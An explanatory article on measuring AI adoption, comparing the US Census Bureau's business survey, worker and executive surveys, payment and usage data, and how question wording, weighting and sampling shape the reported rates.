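# Indirect measures of how widely AI is used, and what they miss

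## What counts as AI use and what each signal can observe

AI diffusion is the spread of AI use across people, organisations and tasks over time. Economists and governments want to measure it because a technology changes jobs, prices or public services only where somebody uses it. Nobody can observe that use directly inside companies and ministries, so researchers infer it from signals: contracts, payments, surveys, AI companies' records about their own products, and traces of AI in published text. Recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

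Some of that disagreement comes from how adoption rates are calculated. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013), a survey of how economists study the spread of new technologies, gives the traditional measure as *m*/*M*, where *m* is the number of producers that have adopted a technology by some date and *M* is the number that could. Over time this fraction usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening near a ceiling. An adoption rate for AI is the same kind of fraction, the share of a stated group (firms, workers or residents) that counts as using AI under a stated definition. Researchers can disagree about what makes someone an adopter and about who belongs in the group.

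### Why researchers have to infer it

A worker can use a chatbot by opening a web page, often for free, and the employer may never know. Earlier technologies such as mainframes and factory robots were harder to miss, because a firm had to order them, find room for them and train people to run them. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) points out that people who use AI every day can honestly tell a survey that they do not, because specialised software may have AI inside it. The person who fills in a company's questionnaire does not always know the answer either. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 10 to 11% of respondents to the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses chose "do not know" in late 2025.

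AI companies can see far more, but only about their own customers, and they decide what to publish. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that organisations buy and manage centrally. The study matched ChatGPT Enterprise customers to US listed companies, but analysed only a random sample of the matches to avoid disclosing too much about OpenAI's business.

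Government use of AI is harder still to observe. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, propose inferring it from the public traces it leaves, much as the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices in 1954 that lithium was the fuel in the new hydrogen bomb. US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but the rule exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses, which are often what outsiders most want to know about. Auditors have also found errors and gaps in the published inventories.

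### From purchase to effect

Suppose a tax office purchases 1,000 chatbot licences and gives 800 staff access by opening accounts for them. In a given month, 300 of them send at least one message, which counts as use, and 40 work with the chatbot for hours every day, which counts as heavy use. Some of them send its drafts to taxpayers almost unchanged, which means the office relies on the output. If letters then go out faster, or with more mistakes, AI has had an effect. A researcher could truthfully report 1,000, 800, 300 or 40 for this office, depending on which stage the data cover.

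The gap between acquiring a technology and deploying it can be large. Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, compared when organisations acquired three kinds of software tool with when they deployed them. They found a significant gap for relational databases and for a family of programming languages, and a very pronounced one for computer-aided software engineering, a set of tools for automating parts of programming. They called this an assimilation gap. A later review by Swanson quotes a definition of it as the difference between cumulative acquisitions and cumulative deployments across a population, though any two steps in adoption could be compared instead. Fichman and Kemerer advised dating diffusion from deployment and being wary of forecasts based on sales.

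With a free account, people can also access and use AI without buying it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau study, Bonney and colleagues (2026) measured AI use by firm, by business function (such as marketing or IT) and by worker task. They found workers using AI for tasks in firms that had not formally adopted it, and firms that had adopted AI but had no workers using it for tasks.

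Contracts and payments record purchases of AI. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that a company may pay for a subscription its staff rarely use. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, 12 of 521 yearly records of listed companies with a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace contain no messages. Surveys mostly record use. They can also cover hours and effects, but Goldschlag expects the answers on effects to get worse over time, because a firm that has made other investments around AI will struggle to say which changes AI caused.

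Usage telemetry, the records a software provider automatically collects about how people use its products, shows both use and heavy use in more detail than anyone could remember for a survey. But it covers only what happens within the product, so a log can include a chatbot's draft without showing whether the user sent, rewrote or deleted it.

Published text begins to provide evidence at about that point. AI-text detectors score passages for signs of AI writing, though they make mistakes. If a detector correctly flags part of a ministry's press release, somebody used AI and the ministry published the result under its own name, which is some evidence of reliance. But published text is only a narrow part of the work, and Atkinson and O'Bryan concede that it might be better evidence of how a bureaucracy produces documents than of the habits of senior policymakers, which matter most.

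Measuring AI's effects requires different data from measuring its use. In slides on AI as a "normal technology", the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan matches surveys to early adoption and economic indicators to the later stage of adaptation. But Goldschlag warns that when employment falls in an occupation where AI could do much of the work, the cause may be something else, such as a change in working from home.

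### How many use it, and how much

Intensity of use is how often, for how long or for how many tasks adopters use AI. An adoption rate leaves it out entirely. Comin and Mestieri observe that the traditional measure counts a company as an adopter when one worker uses the technology and also when all of them do. They split credit cards into two parts, the share of people who have one and the number of payments each cardholder makes, and multiply the two to get payments per person. The same works for a chatbot:

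messages per employee = share of employees who are active × messages per active employee

A firm that averages ten messages per employee per week might have every employee sending ten, or a tenth of them sending a hundred each and the rest sending none. Chatterji and colleagues therefore measure volume by messages and output tokens (the fragments of words that a model produces) per employee, and measure breadth separately by weekly active users per employee.

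How intensively a technology is used can matter more than how widely it is adopted. Comin and Mestieri cite a study of cotton mills around 1910 in which the intensity of spindle and loom use, which an adoption rate would not have measured, accounted for most of the difference in productivity between countries.

### Ten firms, three correct answers

The same facts can give different rates of AI use depending on whether firms or workers are counted. In an economy with one firm of 1,000 workers and nine firms of 10 each, there are 1,090 workers in all. If 400 workers at the large firm and 5 at one small firm use AI, then 20% of firms use it but about 37% of workers do.

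- The firm-weighted rate counts every firm once: 2 of 10, or 20%.
- The employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its staff: 1,010 of 1,090, or 93%.
- The share of workers who use AI is 405 of 1,090, or 37%.

All three rates are correct, but they can change separately. If the eight remaining small firms each have one worker start using AI, the firm-weighted rate rises from 20% to 100%, while the share of workers using AI rises only from 37% to 38%. If instead the large firm doubles its AI users to 800, the share of workers using AI rises to 74% and the other two rates don't change.

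The example is fairly realistic. In Allen's figures for the United States, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms and about 27% of employment, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment. The biggest firms are also the most likely to adopt AI, so weighting by employment raises the rate. American surveys from late 2025 give rates in the same order as the ten-firm example, at 18% of firms, 41% of workers and 78% of firms when weighted by employment, although the surveys also differ in what they count as AI.

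If a firm counts as a user whenever any of its workers uses AI, the employment-weighted rate of firm use must be at least as high as the share of workers who use AI. It can be lower if firms report only official use, because employees' use of tools that their employer has not bought, authorised or noticed then raises the workers' figure but not the firms'.

Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, proposes counting applications instead of firms, where each application is a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose. In one of the paper's examples, the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant that the software company SAP also sells to KPMG's competitors, then connected it to 200,000 pages of its own records of past projects. A payment record would show the same purchase for KPMG as for a competitor that barely used the assistant.

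### What counts, and over what period

Castellacci also complains that studies often use adopting AI, using it, investing in it and innovating with it interchangeably, and rarely state which of these their data record. Patents cover only firms that develop AI, and a single supplier's customer list covers only firms that buy AI from that supplier. Babina (2026) points out in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that datasets that capture different things can lead to different conclusions about how AI affects firms.

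Surveys do measure AI use, but they define it differently. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives, includes robotics and autonomous vehicles in its list of AI technologies. The Real-Time Population Survey, which academic economists designed, covers US adults nationwide and measures workers' use of generative AI only, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video. Results also depend on which purposes count. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) found that across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any business purpose was on average five times the share using it in production.

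Signals also differ in their reference period, the stretch of time that the question or record covers. The Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, counts a customer as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. A firm that uses AI one day in every four weeks, to prepare its invoices, would appear as a user in every monthly count but in only about half of the two-week counts.

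### Sampling error, bias and blind spots

Sampling error arises because a different random sample would have given a slightly different answer, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* answers, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of samples give a share within two standard errors of the true one. The Census survey gets around 20,000 responses per round, so its 18% figure has a margin of error of roughly half a percentage point. The Atlanta Fed's 78% figure, from 1,032 responses, has a margin of about two and a half points. Weighting widens both margins somewhat, but sampling error cannot explain the 60-point gap between the two figures.

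Bias pushes the answer in one direction however many people respond. Only 10 to 15% of the firms that the Census Bureau contacts reply, and if AI users reply more readily than others, the measured rate will be too high. Allen suspects that the pressure on respondents has changed direction over time. Firms worried about security may once have kept quiet about AI, while executives today may feel they ought to report some. Researchers can also introduce bias when they sort the data. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that a classifier assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to editing documents, a task that official job descriptions list for occupations with just 2.4% of workers. Most people edit as part of a larger task, such as writing a legal brief, and the classifier usually could not identify the user's occupation. Researchers can correct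 for a bias if they know its size from another source, as when they reweight a sample that has too many large firms.

A blind spot is a kind of AI use that a measure cannot detect, however large its sample. Payment data miss the use of free tools. A supplier's logs miss the use of rival chatbots and of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. AI-text detectors miss uses that produce no prose, such as an official analysing a spreadsheet with AI. Reweighting cannot correct for a blind spot because the data contain no cases to weight up, so a different kind of measure is needed.

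A figure that misses some AI use is misleading when someone reads it as a total. Chatterji and colleagues compare listed companies that have ChatGPT Enterprise with listed companies that don't, and they warn that the second group may well use other firms' AI. If so, the two groups are more alike in their AI use than they appear, and the comparison may understate how far AI users differ from non-users. Chat logs also lack information about people who don't use AI, as Bick and colleagues point out, so on their own they supply the numerator of *m*/*M* but not the denominator.

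The delay between AI use and the publication of data about it varies just as much. The Census Bureau's larger Annual Business Survey asked in 2023 about AI use in 2020 to 2022 and released the answers in autumn 2024, when the technology had already changed a good deal. The delays below are typical or recent.

| Signal | Group covered | What counts as use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contracts and inventories | Public bodies under a disclosure rule | A purchase, or a use that the agency lists | Months; about four for the 2025 US inventory |
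| Business payments (Ramp) | US businesses that pay through Ramp | Any payment for an AI product in the month | About a month |
| Census survey of businesses | US firms with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Under a month |
| Survey of workers | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Own use of generative AI for the job | About three months |
| Survey of executives | US firms, weighted by employment | The firm's use of any listed AI technology | Under two months |
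| Usage telemetry (ChatGPT Enterprise) | One supplier's customers | Messages sent or tokens produced | About five months |
| Published text | Documents from chosen public sources | Passages that a detector flags | About three months |

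## The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses

The official figure for how many American companies use AI comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, an online questionnaire that the Census Bureau sends out every two weeks. The Bureau began the survey in July 2022 to track business conditions such as revenue, hiring and prices. It added questions about AI in September 2023 and has since reworded the main one twice. The reported share of companies using AI was about 10% in September 2025, 17% two months later and almost 25% in early October 2026. New wording caused almost all of the jump in autumn 2025, but the rise during 2026 looks like real growth.

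### How the Bureau produces the number

Each year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it takes the same percentage of businesses from each industry in each state, then divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 with a similar mix of businesses. It invites a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets an invitation once every twelve weeks. After a year, a business leaves the sample for at least another year. The questionnaire has 24 questions about the past two weeks and the coming six months.

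The sample covers only businesses with employees, so it leaves out people who work for themselves. It also leaves out farms, railways, the postal service, religious organisations and all of public administration, so the survey does not measure AI use in government.

Answering the survey is voluntary. About 20,000 businesses reply in each round, roughly a tenth of those contacted, although in 2024 the Census Bureau still expected at least 30% to reply. The Bureau puts the number of employer businesses at about 5.8 million, so each reply represents around 290 of them on average.

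The Bureau turns the replies into a national rate by weighting them. If it contacts 1,000 businesses of a certain size in Ohio and 50 answer, each answer counts for 20. It first sets the weights by state and size, then adjusts them by industry and size. The published rate is the total weight of the businesses that answered "yes" divided by the total weight of all that answered the question.

The survey's weights correct for lower response rates in some states, industries and sizes of business. But there are only three size classes (up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more), so a firm with 25 employees gets the same size adjustment as one with 25,000. If AI users are more likely to reply than non-users of the same size in the same state and industry, the weights can't correct for that.

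### From production to any business function

Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. The share answering yes was 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% two years later. Allen describes the wording as deliberately conservative, since the Bureau wanted to count significant uses rather than every experiment.

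The question turned out to exclude more than that. Ramp's economist had been complaining for nearly a year that the Bureau was undercounting AI use by businesses. The company's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes a Bureau document on what respondents said in test interviews. Some did not think their business produced goods or services, so they assumed the question was not for them. Others first answered "no" and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

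In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3%. The federal shutdown had cancelled three rounds of the survey, so about eight weeks separated the last reading under the old wording from the first under the new. Under the old question the rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or about 0.6 points every eight weeks. Real growth could therefore account for about 0.6 points of the increase, and the change in wording explains nearly all the rest.

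The size of the jump varied a lot between industries. Among five large industries that Allen compared, the relative increase was smallest in professional services, which includes lawyers, accountants and consultants, at 47%, and largest in manufacturing, at 159%. Professional services rose more in percentage points, by 10.6 compared with 7.5, because manufacturing started from under 5%. The relative increase was likely larger in manufacturing because a factory that used AI only for its marketing couldn't previously say it used AI to produce its goods, while a consultancy that wrote reports with AI could already say it used AI to produce its services.

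The Bureau started a new series with the new question. The old series can't simply be rescaled to match, because the new question raised rates by different amounts in different industries. Multiplying the old rates by 1.47 would be right for professional services but give a figure far too low for manufacturing. As a result, the growth recorded from 2023 to 2025 can't be directly linked to current rates. Ramp's economist spoke to a Census economist who had worked on the survey and opposed the change for this reason.

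### The comparison with Europe

In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used European data to estimate how much AI use the Census Bureau's old question had missed. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey of firms with at least ten employees in 32 countries. Firms tick which of eight AI technologies they use, from text mining and speech recognition to autonomous robots. Those that tick any then say which business functions they use AI for. The survey therefore measures, for the same firms, both the share using AI in production and the share using it for any purpose.

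In early 2025, 7% of US firms reported using AI in production, compared with 4% in the EU. Only Sweden and Austria had higher rates than the United States. The share of EU firms using AI for any purpose was 20%. According to the St. Louis Fed, the most common uses among European firms with AI were marketing and sales (35%) and organising business processes (31%), while about 21% used it in production.

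Across European countries, the rate of AI use in production and the rate for any purpose have a correlation of 0.86. Bick and his co-authors used that relationship and the 7% American rate in production to project an American rate of 34% for any purpose. A few months later, the Bureau asked about use in any business function and found half that rate.

Matching the dates widens the gap. By October 2025 the US production rate had reached 10%, which by the same method would imply a rate of 45.4% for any purpose. That projection is less reliable, though, because it extends the relationship beyond the European data, in which no country had a production rate above 9%.

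There are several possible explanations for the gap:

- **Firm size.** Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. Bick and colleagues removed those firms from the American data too and found a similar gap, so this explains little.
- **The form of the question.** A manager who sees "speech recognition" on a list may remember a tool that a general question about AI would not bring to mind. In support of this, the Bureau found higher rates in 2023–24 when it asked about 18 specific technologies. But that set of questions covered six months and not two weeks, which would raise the rate as well.
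- **The reference period.** Eurostat asks what a firm uses currently, which takes in occasional users that a two-week question misses.
- **Who answers.** Eurostat wants an IT manager or someone similar to respond, while the Census Bureau names no particular person. Surveys of executives find much higher rates than the Census does, which might suggest that Census respondents know too little. However, the same executive survey found 65% in Germany, where Eurostat found 26% with well-placed respondents.
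- **Habit.** Allen suggests that respondents may have got used to thinking that the Bureau is asking about substantial use. If so, the rate should have jumped in late July 2026, when a new sample came in and most of the firms had never seen the old question. It went from 21.5% to 21.8%.

The projection may also be too high. Eurostat's examples of AI in production are mostly industrial, such as finding defects with cameras or inspecting a site with drones. The old American question had broader examples and offered no other function to choose. An American law firm that drafted contracts with a chatbot might have reported this as producing services, while a similar European firm might have reported it as administration. If so, the American 7% already included some uses that European firms reported under other functions, and multiplying it by a European ratio counts those uses twice.

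So the share of firms using any AI was probably higher than 17%, given how much the form of the question matters. But the comparison with Europe is too weak to show that it was 34%.

### Respondents who do not know

The Bureau keeps the 10 to 11% of respondents who answered "do not know" in late 2025 in the denominator, so they affect the published rate in the same way as a "no". Excluding them raises the December 2025 rate from 18% to about 20%. If all of them worked at firms that used AI, the rate would be 28 to 29%, still below the European projection.

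The problem has persisted as AI has become more familiar. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of the Census results, gives 27.6% "yes" and 63.0% "no" for health care and social assistance in the round covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, leaving more than 9% who did not know.

People who wrongly answer "no" are harder to deal with, because nothing in the data identifies them. The obvious case is people who use AI inside other software. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* defines AI broadly enough to include voice recognition and predictive analytics. By that definition, a shop uses AI if its stock-control program forecasts demand by machine learning, but the owner may not think of the program as AI. In the Bureau's test interviews, some people had answered "no" while using AI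 tools included in their software.

Question wording can help a survey count AI tools that the respondent would recognise when prompted, but not AI that nobody at the firm knows is in a product.

### What the AI supplement found

From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the Bureau added a longer set of AI questions to the survey. It pooled answers from all six panels, which gave about 117,000 responses. The Census Bureau (2025) had tested the questions in two rounds of interviews and estimated they would take 20 minutes to answer.

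Bonney and colleagues analysed the survey results in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50 to 60%.

The Atlanta Fed's figure from executives, 78%, is also weighted by employment and is much higher than the 32%. Allen thought that differences in the size of the firms sampled probably accounted for a considerable share of the gap between the 78% and the unweighted Census figure. But weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as the questions or the people answering them.

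The Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production was among the least common, along with distribution and sourcing. Production's low rank fits the European pattern and helps explain why so few businesses reported using AI when asked the old question.

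Workers used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used AI in a business function. Some respondents evidently do not count an employee's use of a chatbot as use by the business. The poster for *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* lists writing or editing as the most common task for generative AI (85%), followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

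The supplement also covered jobs. Two thirds of the firms using AI said it helped with tasks without replacing any or creating new ones. Among firms where AI did replace tasks, 71% said it had replaced only a small number.

The Bureau also asked how AI had affected the firm's total employment in the past six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, set the answers beside those from the first supplement two years earlier:

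| Effect of AI on total employment | Dec 2023 – Feb 2024 | Nov 2025 – Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These percentages are probably shares of the firms that use AI, not of all firms, because 5.4% reported some change in the first supplement, when only about 5% of firms were using AI. If so, about 0.4% of all US firms had cut employment because of AI by early 2026.

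That share is small, but it measures firms, not jobs, so a company that cuts 5,000 positions counts the same as a restaurant that cuts one. Bonney and colleagues also found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions or had invested more in changing their operations around it. After controlling for both factors, they found no significant link between workers' use of AI for tasks and job cuts. These correlations do not show that wider use causes the cuts, but they are a reason not to assume that effects will stay this rare if firms that now use AI in two or three functions extend it to ten.

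### Rates in autumn 2026

In the round covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of US firms said they had used AI in the past two weeks. That was 7.3 percentage points more than in November 2025, and the core question kept the same wording, "any of its business functions", throughout that period. Growth up to the summer was close to what firms had expected. In the winter they predicted a rate of about 22% within six months, and the rate in late July was 21.8%.

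Large firms use AI far more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six rounds up to 4 October for each size of firm, so that every panel counted once:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The average for the largest firms was about 30% in February, so it rose by around ten points in eight months. A chart of the old series had seemed to show their use falling in 2025. Small firms started later, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December and early May, when less than 20% of the smallest firms used AI.

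### The "super intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing laws do not change.

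The Census Bureau reworded the survey starting with the collection that began on 19 October, citing the order. According to Willison, the question is now about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It still covers use in any business function over the past two weeks. Its examples are now mostly uses, such as coding, customer service and pricing, whereas the wording announced in December 2025 mostly listed techniques, such as machine learning.

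The Bureau has kept publishing results every two weeks. Kent Applied gives a rate of 24.6% just before the wording changed, 24.2% in the first round with the new wording, and 25.0% in the second. These differences are within sampling error, so the rewording has had no visible effect on the national rate so far, although the new name and the new examples could have pushed it in opposite directions.

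## Surveys of workers and executives

Surveys of workers and senior executives find much more AI use in the United States than the Census Bureau does. In a Federal Reserve note of April 2026, Allen compared three results from late 2025. About 18% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of employment was at firms whose executives reported using AI. Earlier estimates also varied widely. Allen cites a review by Crane, Green and Soto of 16 surveys, in which estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

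### What separates 18% from 78%

The executives' 78% covers any technology on a list that includes robots and self-driving vehicles. For text generation with large language models alone, the figure is 54%, 13 points above the workers' 41%. Some gap is expected because the employment-weighted rate counts all staff at firms that use AI, including those who don't use it themselves.

The Census figure is harder to reconcile with the executives' answers. Even weighted by employment, it is 32%, which is 22 points below the executives' 54%, although the Census question covers every kind of AI and the executives' figure covers only language models.

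The comparison also works in the other direction, by estimating what the executive survey would show if every US firm counted once. Its unweighted rate for language models is 46.4%, but firms with 250 or more employees supplied 27.4% of the answers and make up only 0.9% of US firms. They account for 56.2% of employment. Allen found similar use of language models in every size class except the largest. If *L* is the rate among firms with at least 250 employees and *S* the rate among all the others, then roughly:

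0.274*L* + 0.726*S* = 46.4 (each answer counts once)

0.562*L* + 0.438*S* = 54 (answers weighted by employment)

This gives about 66% for *L* and 39% for *S*. Nearly all US firms are in the smaller group, so the firm-weighted rate would also be about 39%, or 21 points above the Census figure.

Weighting therefore explains around 15 points of the 60-point gap between 18% and 78%. Another 24 come from firms that reported some other technology, such as machine learning for data processing, but not text generation. The Census definition includes much of this too, but the Census question gives only a few examples of AI, while the executives ticked technologies on a list. The remaining 21 points must come from other differences in the questions or from who answers them.

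Executives are unusually likely to use AI themselves. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* that 62% of people in management occupations used generative AI for work in late 2025. The head of a small firm who drafts letters with ChatGPT can fairly report that the firm uses AI, but an office manager filling in the Census form might not know about it. Bick and colleagues also point out that the executive survey asks about personal use before firm use, which may lead respondents to conflate the two. But across the four countries in the survey, 72% of executives use AI in a typical working week and only 69% report that their firm uses any, so at least a few don't count their own use as the firm's.

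The surveys agree much better on which industries use AI most. Allen's figures for late 2025 put six industries in almost the same order:

| Industry | Firms using AI (Census) | Workers using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

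European data show a similar pattern. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared a 2024 survey of European workers with the share of businesses using AI in 303 combinations of country and industry, and found a correlation of 0.86. In the European countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, the share of workers using AI was on average only 4 percentage points above the share of firms using it. This suggests that much of the American gap comes from how the Census Bureau asks its question.

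### The Real-Time Population Survey

The 41% figure for workers comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which has asked about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. About 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 answer each round online. The survey company Qualtrics recruits them from a panel of about 15 million people who answer surveys for pay. The panel is not a random sample, so Qualtrics targets its invitations to match the national mix of age, sex, education, income and region. The researchers then weight the answers to correct for remaining differences.

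Bick and colleagues copy the wording of many of their questions about work from the Current Population Survey, the government's main household survey of employment. This lets them check their sample against official data. The sample gives similar results for hours, earnings and working from home, none of which they used to select people.

People who answer online surveys for money could still be more comfortable with chatbots than others of the same age and education. Two checks suggest any such bias is modest. The Real-Time Population Survey's estimate of ChatGPT use is close to one from a survey that sampled addresses at random and included people without internet access. Bick and colleagues also surveyed US workers through a different company, Bilendi, in January and February 2026. They found that 43% used generative AI for their jobs, the same share as in the Real-Time Population Survey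 that quarter. This second check is weaker because Bilendi also recruits its panel online.

The main question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", with no minimum amount of use and no time limit. Follow-up questions show how much of the 41% is regular use:

| Use of generative AI at work | November 2025 | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 40.7% | +9.7 points |
| At least once last week | 35.2% | +8.9 points |
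| Every day last week | 12% | +2.9 points |

Daily users made up about 29% of all users in both years, so daily use grew because more people used AI, not because the typical user used it more often.

A Gallup survey of more than 22,000 people also found that 12% of workers used AI daily in autumn 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Nearly half used it at least a few times a year, compared with the other survey's 41%. By February 2026, Gallup's figures were 13% for daily use and 50% for any use, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The two surveys agree on daily use, but their broader rates depend more on whether people count something they do a few times a year.

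In the newest round of the Real-Time Population Survey, from the second quarter of 2026, Bick, Blandin and Deming put the share of workers who use AI at all at 45.2%. That is 10 percentage points higher than a year earlier, far more than sampling error could produce. The 1.8-point rise since the previous quarter is less certain. Each round includes only about 3,500 workers, so the margin of error for a change between two rounds is around 2.4 points. Among managers, use rose from 50% to 72% over the year.

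The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, tracks three US surveys of AI use at work. Use is approaching 50% in Gallup's and Bick's surveys, but has recently fallen in one by Hartley and colleagues.

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". They show workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and ask which ones they do, and which of those generative AI helps with. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but the share is above 70% in only one out of six. No task has an adoption rate above 70%. In their separate survey from early 2026, workers spent 5.2% of all US work hours using generative AI.

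That survey also found lower use in Europe, from 26% of workers in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports that in a more recent European Central Bank survey, 44% of employed respondents in the euro area used AI at least weekly and about 18% daily. European use may have grown quickly during 2026, but the difference between the two surveys is a poor measure of growth because they used different questions and samples.

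### What executives report and expect

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and his co-authors surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run the panels in the first three countries, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. Staff recruit American and British executives by telephone, confirm their positions and do not pay them. The paper presents this as a strength, citing research that found impostors could make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of narrow groups.

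On average, 69% of firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The most common use was generating text (41%). About 30% used machine learning to process data, and a similar share used AI to create images or video. 9% used robotics. In the United Kingdom, the only country with an earlier survey round, the share using AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year.

The executives averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week, including the 28% who used none. Another 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five. To calculate the average, the researchers counted everyone in the one-to-five-hour group as using AI for three hours. If the true average for that group were two hours, the overall average would fall to about 1.2 hours.

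More than 90% of executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29%.

The executives expect larger effects over the next three years, although most still expect none at their own firms. On average they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives predict a 2.3% gain in productivity and a 1.2% fall in employment. In early 2025 British executives predicted a 0.8% fall in employment, and in the latest round they predicted a 1.4% fall.

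These averages may hide large cuts at a few firms. Executives chose from five ranges, and the researchers counted every answer of "more than 5%" as 7.5%. A firm that expected to halve its workforce would be counted as cutting 7.5%. The forecasts also leave out jobs at firms that don't exist yet.

The researchers put the same questions about AI's effects to about 3,000 US employees. The employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5% and productivity by 0.9%, whereas US executives expected it to reduce employment. This may be partly because executives know about hiring plans. UK executives who expected AI to reduce employment thought that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which existing staff might hardly notice.

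Executives' past forecasts for their own firms contained some information about what followed. Firms that expected sales to grow ten percentage points faster than at other firms over the next year saw them grow about five points faster, and the results for employment were similar. But forecasting next year's sales is a more familiar task than isolating AI's effect over three years, and the researchers can't yet check the AI forecasts against outcomes.

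A later survey of 734 executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) supports the general picture. It found that most firms used AI only lightly, mainly through subscriptions. On balance, the companies expected small job losses in the near term. In Germany, a Bundesbank survey found that 68% of firms were using generative AI or planned to by the end of the year, but only 7% used it on a large scale (EconoTimes, *German companies lag in large-scale AI use, BIS publication says*, 2026).

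The newest round of the executive survey, from May to July 2026, added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. In most of the seven countries, firms forecast that they would use less generative AI in three years, with the largest declines in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. This is hard to believe given how fast use is growing. Executives may tick fewer boxes when they think about the future, in which case their forecasts of adoption are less reliable than their reports of current use.

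### Errors in the answers

Firms underreport AI use when their employees use it without approval. Early surveys found a fair amount of unapproved use, but Allen doubts that it still explains much of the difference between surveys, because so many executives now say their firms use AI. Allen infers this from the executives' answers rather than from a measurement of unapproved use. An executive who knows about one official chatbot will correctly report that the firm uses AI, but may not know about the other tools that staff use.

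The Census data suggest that unreported use is still common. Firms that report AI use account for 32% of employment, but 41% of workers use generative AI. Even if every worker at those firms used it, another 9% of all workers would have to be using it elsewhere. Some of them work for the government or for themselves, and the Census survey doesn't cover either group. But many workers at the firms that report AI use surely don't use it, so the share of workers using it elsewhere is probably well above 9%. Their employers may not know about this use, or may not think of it as use by the business.

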